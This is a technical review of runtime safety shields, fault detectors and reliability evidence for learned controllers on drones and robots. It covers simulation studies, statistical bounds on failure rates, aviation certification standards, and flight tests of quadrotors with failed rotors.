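### A shield that estimates changed dynamics

Kwon and colleagues tested their adaptive shield on two simulated ground robots that perform tasks among obstacles. Each episode has its own gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction, which the shield must infer from the robot's motion. These are not actuator faults, although some have similar effects. Doubling the mass halves the acceleration from a given force, much as a 50% loss of actuator effectiveness would. But a single weak wheel would also make a robot veer, and no choice of mass or friction reproduces a stuck wheel.

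The shield predicts motion with a weighted combination of functions learned from a million recorded steps, and the controller receives the current weights as an input. Far from obstacles, the shield lets the controller's action through unchecked. Near them, it predicts the clearance that each of several candidate actions would leave and subtracts the conformal error bound twice, once for the robot's position and once for the obstacle's. It then picks at random among the best candidates that have enough clearance after the subtraction. If none do, it picks the candidate with the most clearance.

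Because of this last rule, the shield may knowingly execute an action that has failed its check. The bound on the average cost rate accounts for this:

long-run share of unsafe steps ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds its bound, set at 2%, and ε is the long-run share of steps at which no safe candidate exists. The formula gives a bound of 2% if ε is zero and 11.8% if ε is 10%. The theorem sets no limit on ε, so the formula guarantees little until someone measures ε. The theorem also assumes that the error bound holds with 98% probability. For the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield collects calibration data and applies no conformal margin, so the robot has the least protection when the shield has the least data on its dynamics.

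Kwon and colleagues tested generalization by setting numerical parameters outside their training range. The parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and from 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5 in the test, which also had more obstacles. They combined the shield with a training penalty on risky actions and compared this combination with six methods that received the true parameter values. They report that the combination had few violations and high rewards on the unseen parameters. Some of the other methods also had few violations but earned less reward.

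The paper plots these results without giving the numbers. Its tables cover the training conditions, where the shield's benefit is harder to see. The next table gives the percentage of unsafe steps for the simpler of the two robots. The base method is RCPO, a standard algorithm for learning under safety constraints. The last column gives the range over four settings for the number of candidate actions.

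| Task | Base method | With penalty | With penalty and shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 2.50 | 2.37 | 1.96–2.34 |
| Press a button | 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.58–2.43 |
| Push an object | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.51–0.90 |
| Drive in a circle | 2.47 | 1.55 | 1.38–2.16 |

Each figure averages only three training runs, and most of the differences are no larger than the spread between runs. Kwon and colleagues attribute the erratic effect of the number of candidates to random sampling and large prediction errors. Even without a shield, the base method's rates are close to or below 2%, so meeting a 2% bound on these tasks would be weak evidence that the shield works.

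The full check ran in 7 to 29% of steps and made episodes take 5 to 45% longer to compute. The first range counts checks rather than changed actions, so it doesn't show how often the shield intervened needlessly. The paper warns of false confidence when the training data cover extreme dynamics poorly, and recommends using the shield as one of several layers of protection.

### Correcting actions or observations

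A shield can intervene constantly and still not help. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated delivery drones on crossing and merging routes, about 65 per episode. Once a second, each drone's learned controller slowed it down, held its speed or sped it up. Two drones within 100 m of each other counted as a near mid-air collision. The controller had been trained with accurate satellite navigation, but in the test an adversary shifted the reported positions by up to 60 m and the speeds by up to 2 m/s, so that converging drones appeared further apart than they were.

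Zongo and Wei compared two filters that both first work out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported data. The action filter applies a barrier condition to that situation and replaces any command that breaks it. The observation filter passes the situation to the controller as if it were real and does not change the controller's decision.

The action filter gave no measurable improvement. At its most cautious setting, it overrode nearly every command when navigation was only slightly degraded, and this did not help either. A command that met the barrier condition was almost always available, so a lack of options does not explain the failure. With the observation filter, near collisions fell from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02. The table gives the rates at some degradation levels, with 100 episodes at each.

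| Degradation (1 = full shift) | Near collisions per episode, no filter | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. The barrier condition covers the next second, whereas the controller learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over a longer time. Overriding one command can break such a sequence. A second cause may be that the action filter's prediction assumes constant speeds for the other drones, although they run the same controller and are also changing speed. The result applies to one hand-made barrier function and three possible commands. A barrier function trained together with the controller might do better.

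The controller had not seen the degradation before, but the filter has a model of the error built in and needs an assumed maximum for it. The results above use a maximum of 0.7, which worked well across the same levels. At full degradation the real error exceeded this maximum, yet near collisions still fell by 89%. This is encouraging, although the filter's model still included the right kind of error. The filter also assumes that headings are correct, and Zongo and Wei note that an attacker who could falsify them might defeat it.

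With accurate navigation, near collisions rose from 2 to 8 in 100 episodes when the observation filter was on. If the filter made no difference and near collisions were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the increase could be chance. With degraded navigation, near collisions averaged about 0.25 per episode without the filter and about 0.02 with it. If the increase under accurate navigation is real, a filter that is always on would reduce the total only if navigation were degraded in more than about a fifth of episodes. A monitor that switched the filter on only when needed would avoid the extra near collisions, provided it detected the degradation in time.

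Correcting observations could also help with a known loss of effectiveness. If the car's brakes work at 40% and software multiplies the measured distance to the wall by 0.4, a controller that stops correctly with full brakes will also stop in time with the weak ones. This correction requires the 40% figure, and no change to the measured distance would help if the brakes failed completely.

### A shield that flies the vehicle itself

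In *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026), the shield clearly improved safety, but many missions still ended in a crash. A simulated quadrotor flew between waypoints in computer-generated forests, using a camera with a 73° field of view. The learned controllers flew poorly. One version, trained to imitate an expert, matched the expert's recorded commands with a median error of 0.02 m/s but failed all 60 of its missions, because it had mostly learned to repeat its own last command. The six controllers used in the main test came from further training on situations the controller had reached in its own flights.

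The shield keeps a 15-second memory of nearby obstacles so it can account for those the camera no longer shows. It uses a barrier condition to adjust the commanded velocity, limits motion outside the field of view and enforces a minimum altitude. If the craft gets too close to an obstacle, the shield takes over, backs up along the path just flown and then moves the craft gently towards the next waypoint. Each controller flew the same 180 missions with and without the shield.

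| Outcome | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 11–21% | 43–52% |
| Crash | 72–82% | 22–43% |
| Out of time | 1–3% | 10–23% |

The improvement was similar for all six controllers, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the reduction in crashes came from flights that ran out of time instead of crashing. With the best controller, the shield repeatedly interrupted these flights, which had typically reached 71% of their waypoints when time ran out. That controller also failed 12 missions with the shield that it completed without it. Repeated flights of the same missions gave slightly different totals, so the shield may not have caused all 12 failures.

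Many of the remaining crashes happened during the shield's own manoeuvres. In a pilot test on 36 missions, the first version of the shield reduced crashes from 27 to 11, but the shield was flying the craft in 10 of those 11. Most of the collisions were with obstacles beside or behind the camera. Lee revised the shield to back up more slowly and to check its own manoeuvres against the barrier condition. Crashes fell to nine, and the shield was flying in seven of them. Nearly all the collisions were now with obstacles in plain view.

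The delay between command and motion explains some of these failures. The craft begins to respond after 0.24 seconds and then approaches the new velocity gradually, with a time constant of 0.5 seconds. The barrier condition looks 0.4 seconds ahead, which covers the initial delay but not all of the gradual response. In two of the crashes, the craft hit the ground after descending at around 3 m/s. At that speed it travels 0.7 m before it responds and another 1.5 m before it stops, but the altitude limit was only 0.8 m above the ground. Lee provides no formal guarantee for the shield.

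The motors were healthy throughout, so the experiment tests the shield against a bad controller rather than a motor fault. A weak rotor would reduce the thrust available to stop a descent and could make these crashes more frequent. The forests were new to the controllers, but Lee had used one mission in each to revise the shield. The best controller succeeded on 52.1% of the other 144 missions, close to its overall 52.2%, although those missions used the same forests.

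### Detectors trained on healthy flight

Some detectors learn only from healthy flights, so every fault is new to them. One common type is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs data from healthy flights well and unfamiliar data badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. Another type measures how far the data lie from the healthy average and adds up the deviations over time. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) uses detectors of both types as baselines on recordings of drones with chipped propellers.

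Weak actuators can be hard for such methods to detect. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combines rule checking with unsupervised learning, which needs no labelled faults. The combination detected 93.84% of anomalous data on average over several kinds of fault, but only 68% for a simulated loss of throttle. The rules alone caught 28.08%. According to the paper, the loss was too mild to look abnormal throughout the mission. These figures appear to count data points, not whole flights, so the monitor could have caught every loss of throttle, but only during the more demanding manoeuvres.

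The monitor needs to detect an actuator fault before a demanding manoeuvre begins. If one rotor of the *MAVEN* quadrotor, which can lift 3.5 times its weight, loses 20% of its effectiveness, the shortfall in hover is 5% of the craft's weight, and the controller can easily make it up. In an emergency climb at full power, the shortfall is 17.5%, and the controller has no spare thrust to compensate. The fault is easiest to detect during the climb, when the shield is already relying on the missing thrust.

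Test data are also limited. *UAV-SEAD* (2026) describes ALFA, a collection of real flights by fixed-wing drones, as the most widely used dataset in this field. ALFA contains 24 scenarios with actuator faults, such as stuck rudders, ailerons and elevators. A detector that caught all 24 could still have a true miss rate of almost 12%, at the 95% confidence level. One of the propeller datasets in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* has 9,261 faulty segments and only 343 healthy ones, so a detector that always raised the alarm would be 96% accurate on it.

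### False alarms and missed faults

In *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*, 2.33% of healthy data broke the rules and 0.58% triggered the unsupervised part. If the rules ran once a second and their errors were independent, there would be a false alarm about every 43 seconds. That is too often for a warning light, let alone for deploying a parachute. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many of the false ones but add to the delay.

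Aero-VPA contains a monitor set to avoid false alarms. Five networks predict what will happen next, and if they disagree too much, the drone slows down or stops. Lee calibrated the threshold for about 0.05 false alarms a minute, or three an hour. The monitor was not active in the last second before any of the 27 recorded crashes without the shield. If real faults occurred once in 1,000 flight hours, this threshold would still produce 3,000 false alarms for every fault.

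*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of the trade-off, using a robot arm. It trains a barrier function on 20 fault-free runs and stops the arm once enough evidence of danger has accumulated. The test included 180 runs with injected faults.

| Alarm setting | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| No stopping | – | 83 |
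| Lower threshold | 137 | 19 |
| Higher threshold | 63 | 65 |

The higher threshold missed many faults that moved the arm out of its safe set before enough evidence had built up. It brought no visible benefit, because even the lower threshold raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs. However, the lower threshold stopped at least 54 runs that would have stayed safe, since it raised 137 alarms when only 83 runs became unsafe without it. Whether those stops were needless depends on the definition, because the arm was faulty but not about to do harm.

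Thirty runs are too few to rule out frequent false alarms. The table below gives the highest true rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with no false alarms in a given number of healthy runs.

| Healthy runs | Where a test had this many | Highest plausible false-alarm rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Hexarotor flights in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* | 39% |
| 30 | Robot arm | 9.5% |
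| 200 | Garg and colleagues' quadrotor | 1.5% |

Even the last figure would mean a false alarm in one of every 67 flights. On a drone over a busy road, the response to a false alarm may be more dangerous than a minor fault. To limit this risk on a simulated humanoid robot, *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* uses a correcting controller that acts only when performance has been poor for some time. This delay suits a gradual loss of performance better than a rotor that stops near the ground.

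### Shields tested against held-out actuator faults

None of the aircraft simulations above tests a shield against an actuator fault that was held out from training and design. Garg and colleagues tested a shield with a dead motor, but they had trained the detector on dead motors. Autenrieb and colleagues designed their quadrotor filter for the type of actuator mismatch it faced in simulation. Zongo and Wei simulated drones with faulty navigation, not faulty actuators, and Lee simulated a drone with no fault. The correcting controller for the humanoid robot was tested on actuator faults introduced only after training, but it is not a safety shield.

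The robot arm comes closest, because its barrier function was trained without faulty runs. Its safe response is much simpler than an aircraft's, since an arm can often stop where it is, while a drone has to keep flying with the damaged actuator until it lands.

A test of all three together would need healthy and faulty flights, each with and without the shield. The healthy flights matter because a filter that helps in an emergency may do harm the rest of the time, as Zongo and Wei's results show. Lee calculates that a test needs about 356 missions per method for the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70%. Comparing flights with and without the shield for each of ten held-out faults would then take more than 7,000 faulty flights, although flying the same missions in both conditions should reduce the number.

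## What simulation can show about flight

A simulator can run thousands of dangerous faults overnight without damaging an aircraft. It can also run the same fault twice, from the same state and with the same gusts, once with the shield on and once with it off. Real flights don't allow this comparison. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points out that if a self-driving car's monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct from the log what would have happened without the braking.

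Simulation is especially good at finding counterexamples. Suppose designers claim that a shield keeps a drone off the ground whenever one rotor loses up to 50% of its thrust. If the drone crashes in a run with a 43% loss, that refutes the claim, as long as the run started from a state the claim covers and a simulator error didn't cause the crash. Engineers can check for this by replaying the run with a more detailed model. Even many successful runs would not prove the claim, because they may not include a combination of thrust loss, speed and height that causes a crash.

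A claim about rates, however, can still be true after a crash. One crash in 10,000 runs is compatible with the claim that fewer than 1% of such faults lead to a crash, and statistics can measure how much the successful runs support that claim.

### What a clean test record shows

If every run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

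(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives −n ln(1 − p) ≈ 3. For small p, the left side is close to np, so the bound is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. The false-alarm limits in the previous section come from the exact equation.

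A shield that completes 1,000 runs without a failure may still fail in up to 0.3% of runs. Lowering that bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 runs without a failure. The runs must also be independent, because engineers may learn little more from a hundred runs that differ only slightly in the wind than from one.

The bound covers only the mix of faults that the testers sampled. Suppose all 1,000 runs used stuck rudders and ailerons, but 2% of the faults in service are stuck elevators, which the shield cannot handle. The true failure rate is then at least 2%, almost seven times the bound. More runs with these faults would lower the bound and make it more misleading. If the testers divide 1,000 clean runs equally among ten kinds of fault, the bound for each kind is 3%, because each is tested in only 100 runs. For faults that nobody has thought of, testers have no known mix to sample from.

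A clean record also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this point about test evidence for reliability claims. It adds that reusing evidence from an earlier version is probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because engineers cannot explain what the models do. The count for Lee's drone shield had to restart because the shield changed after a pilot test.

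### A billion flight hours

Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years.

Butler and Finelli made the best-known version of this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives it an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Ten copies running continuously would take an average of 114,000 years to produce one failure.

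They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is redundancy. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million executions, and do so independently, a majority vote fails about three times in a trillion. But an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 separately programmed versions found many more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Testing cannot establish independence either when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If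 they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely not include a shared failure.

The same mistake is easy to make with a controller and its shield. Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the shield fails to correct one dangerous command in 10,000. Multiplying these figures gives one accident in 100 million hours. But if an actuator fault that causes both to fail occurs once in a million hours, accidents are at least 100 times as frequent.

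Simulation can accumulate test hours much faster than real flight. A thousand computers, each simulating flight at 1,000 times its real speed, would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli doubted that accelerated tests would help with flight control, because the software handles ten or more inputs a second and real-time systems tend to use the full capacity of their computers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on a similar argument that they first submitted for publication in 1990, and conclude that faster, cheaper computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible.

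The main doubt is then about the test itself, including the test oracle, the method for judging whether each run succeeded. If engineers think there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out an effect that would make the shield fail, no number of successful simulated runs can raise their confidence in the shield above 99%.

### Prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and this knowledge can reduce the number of hours they need. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is already at or below some ambitious goal ε. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this belief and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.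 For a clean record, the amount of testing that gives 95% confidence in a failure rate below p works out at about

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars that should cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are already 100 times safer than people needs only 69 million. With 10% confidence, the figure rises to 476 million, because the method requires more miles than the classical one when the prior evidence is weak.

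For the aircraft target of one failure in a billion hours, prior confidence of 90% that the system is 100 times better than required would reduce the test from 3 billion hours to about 755 million, which is still 86,000 years. At θ = 0.95 the formula gives zero, because the assessor already believes the conclusion with the required confidence. Prior evidence therefore makes the test short enough to run only if that evidence nearly establishes the claim on its own, and such strong confidence is hard to justify for a fault that the designers never considered.

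Changes to the system weaken the evidence again. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and its makers then update it. If the assessor is 99% sure the new version is no worse, the updated car needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the car needs about 170 million, more than the original version did.

### Stress tests

Testers can also inject faults instead of waiting for them. The rate of accidents due to actuator faults is the rate of those faults multiplied by the probability that one leads to an accident. If an actuator fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, the shield can meet a target of one such accident in a billion hours by failing on no more than one fault in 10,000. Simulating 30,000 faults without an accident would support that failure rate, and a simulator can easily run that many.

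The calculation avoids the need for billions of hours of testing, but it assumes that the fault rate is right, the injected faults match those in service, and the simulator is accurate. Engineers have to support each assumption with other evidence.

Importance sampling tests the most dangerous cases more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. If faults close to the ground make up 1% of real faults but 50% of the test, each failure among them counts as 0.02 of a failure. The correction depends on the assumed 1% being accurate. If the true share is 5%, the test underestimates the contribution of these faults to the failure rate by a factor of five. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have used such methods to test self-driving cars, and that these methods typically need detailed data or a validated model.

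### Proofs of simple parts

A third reply to Butler and Finelli combines testing with proof. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider two channels, either of which can bring a system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and fails on a given demand with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple that engineers may be able to prove it free of any fault that could make it fail, and p_B is the probability that they are wrong. The system then fails on a given demand with a probability of at most

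p_A × p_B

If both values are one in 1,000, the bound is one in a million. The two channels need not fail independently, because a perfect program handles every demand, including those that are difficult for channel A and might also be difficult for an ordinary backup. The idea grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code has a much simpler hard-wired backup. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to aircraft in which a simple monitor watches a complex system.

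A small shield with a formal proof looks like a good candidate for channel B, but Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of their analysis. To allow for actuator faults that the proof does not cover, a cautious designer would add a term to the bound:

p_A × p_B + q

Here q is the probability that an actuator fault that the proof does not cover is present when the shield has to act. If q is one in 100,000, it contributes ten times as much as the product in the example above. Proving the shield for more faults reduces q, while further checks of the existing proof reduce only p_B.

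p_B is also hard to estimate. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property of software later turns out to be false.

### What simulators leave out after an actuator fault

An actuator fault can push a vehicle into conditions that its simulator represents badly. This is a common problem with aerodynamic models, because most of their data come from ordinary flight. A typical wing's lift grows roughly in proportion to its angle to the oncoming air, up to about 15°. A model that extends this trend to 30° predicts twice as much lift as at 15°, but a real wing at 30° has stalled and produces far less. In such a simulator, a shield could recover from a dive by pulling up harder than the real aircraft can.

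A rotor fault can also make a quadrotor draw more power from its battery. A quadrotor that loses one rotor and idles the opposite one has to hover on the other two, each carrying twice its usual load. A rotor's ideal power in hover grows as its thrust to the power 1.5, so each working rotor needs about 2.8 times its normal power, and the whole craft needs 41% more. The extra current lowers the battery's voltage, which lowers the motors' top speed. Because thrust grows with the square of speed, a 10% drop in top speed removes 19% of the maximum thrust. In the *MAVEN* quadrotor, two rotors can normally lift 1.75 times the craft's weight, but after this drop they could lift only about 1.4 times its weight.

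Many simulators represent a chipped propeller as a loss of thrust and ignore the vibration. If a propeller on a 1 kg quadrotor loses half a gram at 5 cm from the hub while turning 100 times a second, the imbalance pulls on the frame with a rotating force of about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of the craft. This can loosen parts and disturb the motion sensors. In data sampled every 10 milliseconds, a vibration at exactly 100 cycles per second looks like a constant offset unless a filter removes it before sampling.

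An actuator fault can also affect other sensors. A stuck rudder may make an aircraft fly partly sideways, which distorts the pressure readings used to calculate its airspeed. Larger motor currents create magnetic fields that can disturb a drone's compass. The monitor may then receive bad data because of the fault it is supposed to identify.

Structural damage is harder to simulate because it changes the vehicle itself. A broken linkage can leave a control surface free to flutter, and the flutter can break the surface off, shifting the centre of gravity and altering the airflow over the tail. A simulator that only multiplies the command by an effectiveness factor cannot produce this sequence.

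Timing errors are easy to overlook in simulation because many simulators pause while the control software finishes each calculation. The extra computing time for a shield such as Kwon and colleagues' therefore doesn't affect safety in the simulator, but a real vehicle keeps moving during the calculation. In the earlier example of a fault that pushes a vehicle towards a boundary, increasing the response time from 0.5 to 0.6 s would raise the required margin from 1.5 m to about 2.2 m.

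These omissions can make a shield look better or worse than it is. Vibration can make a chipped propeller easier to detect in flight than in simulation, but less thrust, less lift and longer delays all make recovery harder. Engineers can vary these quantities in the simulator to see how much the result depends on them, but only for effects they know about.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose in *AI Sandboxes* that a claim can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Under this rule, a million simulated recoveries cannot support a claim about recovery from a stall if nobody has checked how the simulator models airflow beyond the stall.

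### Software-only and hardware-in-the-loop tests

A software-only test runs the flight program and the simulated vehicle on ordinary computers, which is cheap and allows many copies to run at once. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real flight computer runs the program and exchanges signals with the simulated vehicle. This can reveal a calculation that takes too long, a message that arrives late or a driver that handles a failed device badly. According to Singh and colleagues, such rigs provide evidence about real code, devices and timing, but cannot establish how a system behaves in the field without further evidence that the results transfer.

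In *RflyMAD*, Le, Jin and colleagues (2023) used both methods to build a public dataset of multicopter faults. It contains 2,566 software-only flights, 2,566 hardware-in-the-loop flights and 497 real flights. All three types of flight use the open-source PX4 autopilot. The table shows which parts of each test were real.

| Part of the test | Software-only | Hardware-in-the-loop | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
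| Autopilot program | Real | Real | Real |
| Autopilot computer | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Sensors | Simulated | Simulated | Real |
| Motors, frame and air | Simulated | Simulated | Real |
| Motor fault | Scaled signal | Scaled signal | Scaled signal |

In the hardware-in-the-loop flights, Le and colleagues replaced the signals from the autopilot's own sensors with simulated ones, so the flights could show how the real computer responds to a fault but not how the fault disturbs real sensors. Some rigs include more hardware, such as a stand described by Singh and colleagues on which a real robot gripper handles a load while the rest of the warehouse is simulated. Engineers could mount a real aircraft actuator on a similar rig, physically jam it, and measure the result, although the air loads would still come from a model.

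Even in the real flights in *RflyMAD*, the motors were intact, and modified autopilot software imitated motor faults by scaling the motor signals, much as the simulator did. The real flights also included few severe faults, because of the cost, and no propeller damage or low-voltage faults, though the simulated data includes both.

### A fault detector moved from simulation to flight

Le and colleagues also measured how well a detector trained in simulation works on real flights. They trained a small neural network to recognise a drop in one motor's thrust from 100% to 85% while a quadrotor hovered. Each sample contained the quadrotor's velocity, acceleration, rotation rates and orientation. The simulated and real quadrotors were the same size. Half of the samples included the fault, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

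| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software-only | Hardware-in-the-loop | 97% |
| Software-only | Real flight | 63% |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real flight | 55.9% |
| Software-only plus 10% of the real training data | Real flight | 96% |
| Hardware-in-the-loop plus 10% of the real training data | Real flight | 95.8% |

The detector trained on software-only flights scored 34 percentage points lower on real flights than on simulated ones. The one trained on hardware-in-the-loop flights did little better than guessing. With 140 test samples, each figure is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so this doesn't show that hardware-in-the-loop data are worse. The 97% in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because both kinds of simulation use the same model of the vehicle and share its errors.

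The fault was mild, which probably made the transfer harder. In hover, a 15% loss in one of four motors removes less than 4% of the total lift, and the autopilot soon compensates. Ordinary differences between the simulator and the real craft may affect the data more than the fault does. Part of the drop may also come from how the data were recorded. The simulated samples contain the exact motion the simulator computed, while the real samples come from the autopilot's log, which includes sensor noise and estimation errors. Using the autopilot's log in both cases would show how much of the drop is due to the physics.

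Adding 10% of the real training data, or 40 samples, raised accuracy sharply, to about 96%, and methods for adapting a model to new data raised it to between 97% and 99.1%. With real data alone, accuracy ranged from 45.7% to 100% and generally rose as the share of the real training data increased from 10% to 90%. Le and colleagues conclude that simulation can replace roughly 40% of the real flight data. They selected samples at random and do not mention keeping samples from the same flight together, so some of the improvement could come from using the same flights in both training and testing.

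Half of those 40 samples would have to show the fault, so nobody has them for a held-out fault. The results without real data are therefore more relevant. Designers could still combine simulated faults with real healthy flights, which are much easier to collect, but Le and colleagues did not test this. Their experiment covers one fault, one flight condition and one type of network, so the size of the drop may be very different for a stuck elevator or a dead rotor.

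### What aviation standards accept

Aviation standards have mostly avoided the billion-hour problem by regulating how engineers develop and check software instead of requiring them to measure its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini criticised DO-178B, an earlier version of the main standard for airborne software, for requiring a very low probability of failure, accepting that nobody could demonstrate it, and then relying on weaker evidence. They report that some people have since used their argument to defend the standard, saying that it could not have asked for the impossible. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but thinks this is unlikely to be practical in every case and therefore unlikely to become an explicit objective in standards.

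The most relevant standard for shields is ASTM F3269. It describes how to keep an aircraft function within safe bounds when that function is too complex for ordinary certification. It uses the Simplex arrangement, with a "recovery function" as the backup controller, so engineers can focus their most rigorous checks on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. For actuator faults, they would have to check whether the recovery function still works with the damaged actuator.

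Machine learning is a problem for development-based standards because a network's behavior comes from training data, so engineers cannot trace each part of that behavior to a written requirement. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and left more autonomous systems for later. That same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap that distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. A shield that refits a learned model during flight would resemble the second kind. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these technologies with confidence.

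The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether existing standards suit machine learning and outlined what a new one would need. The committee's main project is that new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. Slides from August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, lists ED-324 as still under development.

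Several of the fault-tolerant controllers described earlier use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, and guidance for them may take longer. EUROCAE plans a separate document on the reinforcement learning questions that ED-324 leaves open and aims to publish it by the end of June 2027.

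## Flight tests with failed actuators

A real flight includes the airflow, vibration and sensor errors that a simulator may get wrong. It also puts the vehicle at risk, so researchers usually report only a few flights, with a fault they chose and could control. Small quadrotors suit this work because they are cheap to repair and can fly indoors.

### A quadrotor in a forest

In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) flew a quadrotor with one failed rotor through a forest for which it had no map. The test area measured about 30 by 20 m, and the narrowest gap was less than 1 m wide. The quadrotor flew at 0.8 m/s and deviated from its planned path by about 9 cm on average, while wind moved the branches around it.

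The quadrotor spun up to twice a second during the flight. One rotor had failed and the opposite one idled for balance, so the two that remained turned in the same direction, and the drag on them spun the body the other way. Zhou and colleagues fitted plates to the landing gear to slow the spin, and used a laser scanner that covers every horizontal direction.

After a failure, the planning software also lowers the acceleration it commands, on the cautious assumption that only two rotors still produce thrust. For a quadrotor that can normally lift 3.5 times its weight, the greatest horizontal acceleration in level flight would drop from about 33 to 14 m/s², ignoring air resistance, so the craft would need more than twice the distance to stop. The planner heavily penalizes paths that pass within 0.3 m of an obstacle. This makes such paths unlikely but doesn't rule them out, so the planner is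 not a shield with a safety guarantee.

The paper does not say whether the rotor failed during the forest flight or before take-off, so the flight shows only that a quadrotor can navigate with a failed rotor. The other experiments provide evidence that it can survive the moment of failure.

### Why a broken propeller is harder to diagnose

In those experiments the software had to work out for itself which rotor had failed. During normal flight it runs two checks:

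- It compares each motor's measured speed with the commanded speed, and treats the motor as failed if the ratio drops to 20% or less.
- It estimates from the craft's accelerations how much thrust each rotor is missing, and treats a propeller as failed if the loss exceeds 80% of a rotor's maximum thrust.

A motor stopped by software fails the speed check almost immediately. A lost propeller takes longer to detect because the motor still turns at the commanded speed and passes the check. The fault appears only in the craft's motion, and the software has to filter out measurement noise to detect it reliably. In simulated hovering flight, detection took 0.032 s for a stopped motor and 0.105 s for a lost propeller.

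Zhou and colleagues argue that damaged propellers and broken motor arms are harder to diagnose than the motor stoppages that many researchers trigger in software, often in hover or slow flight. Both checks could fail to diagnose a broken arm correctly, and the experiments did not include one. The motor may still turn at the right speed while the propeller produces full thrust in the wrong direction. The second check assumes that every rotor is still in its usual position and pointing upwards, so it could identify the wrong rotor as faulty.

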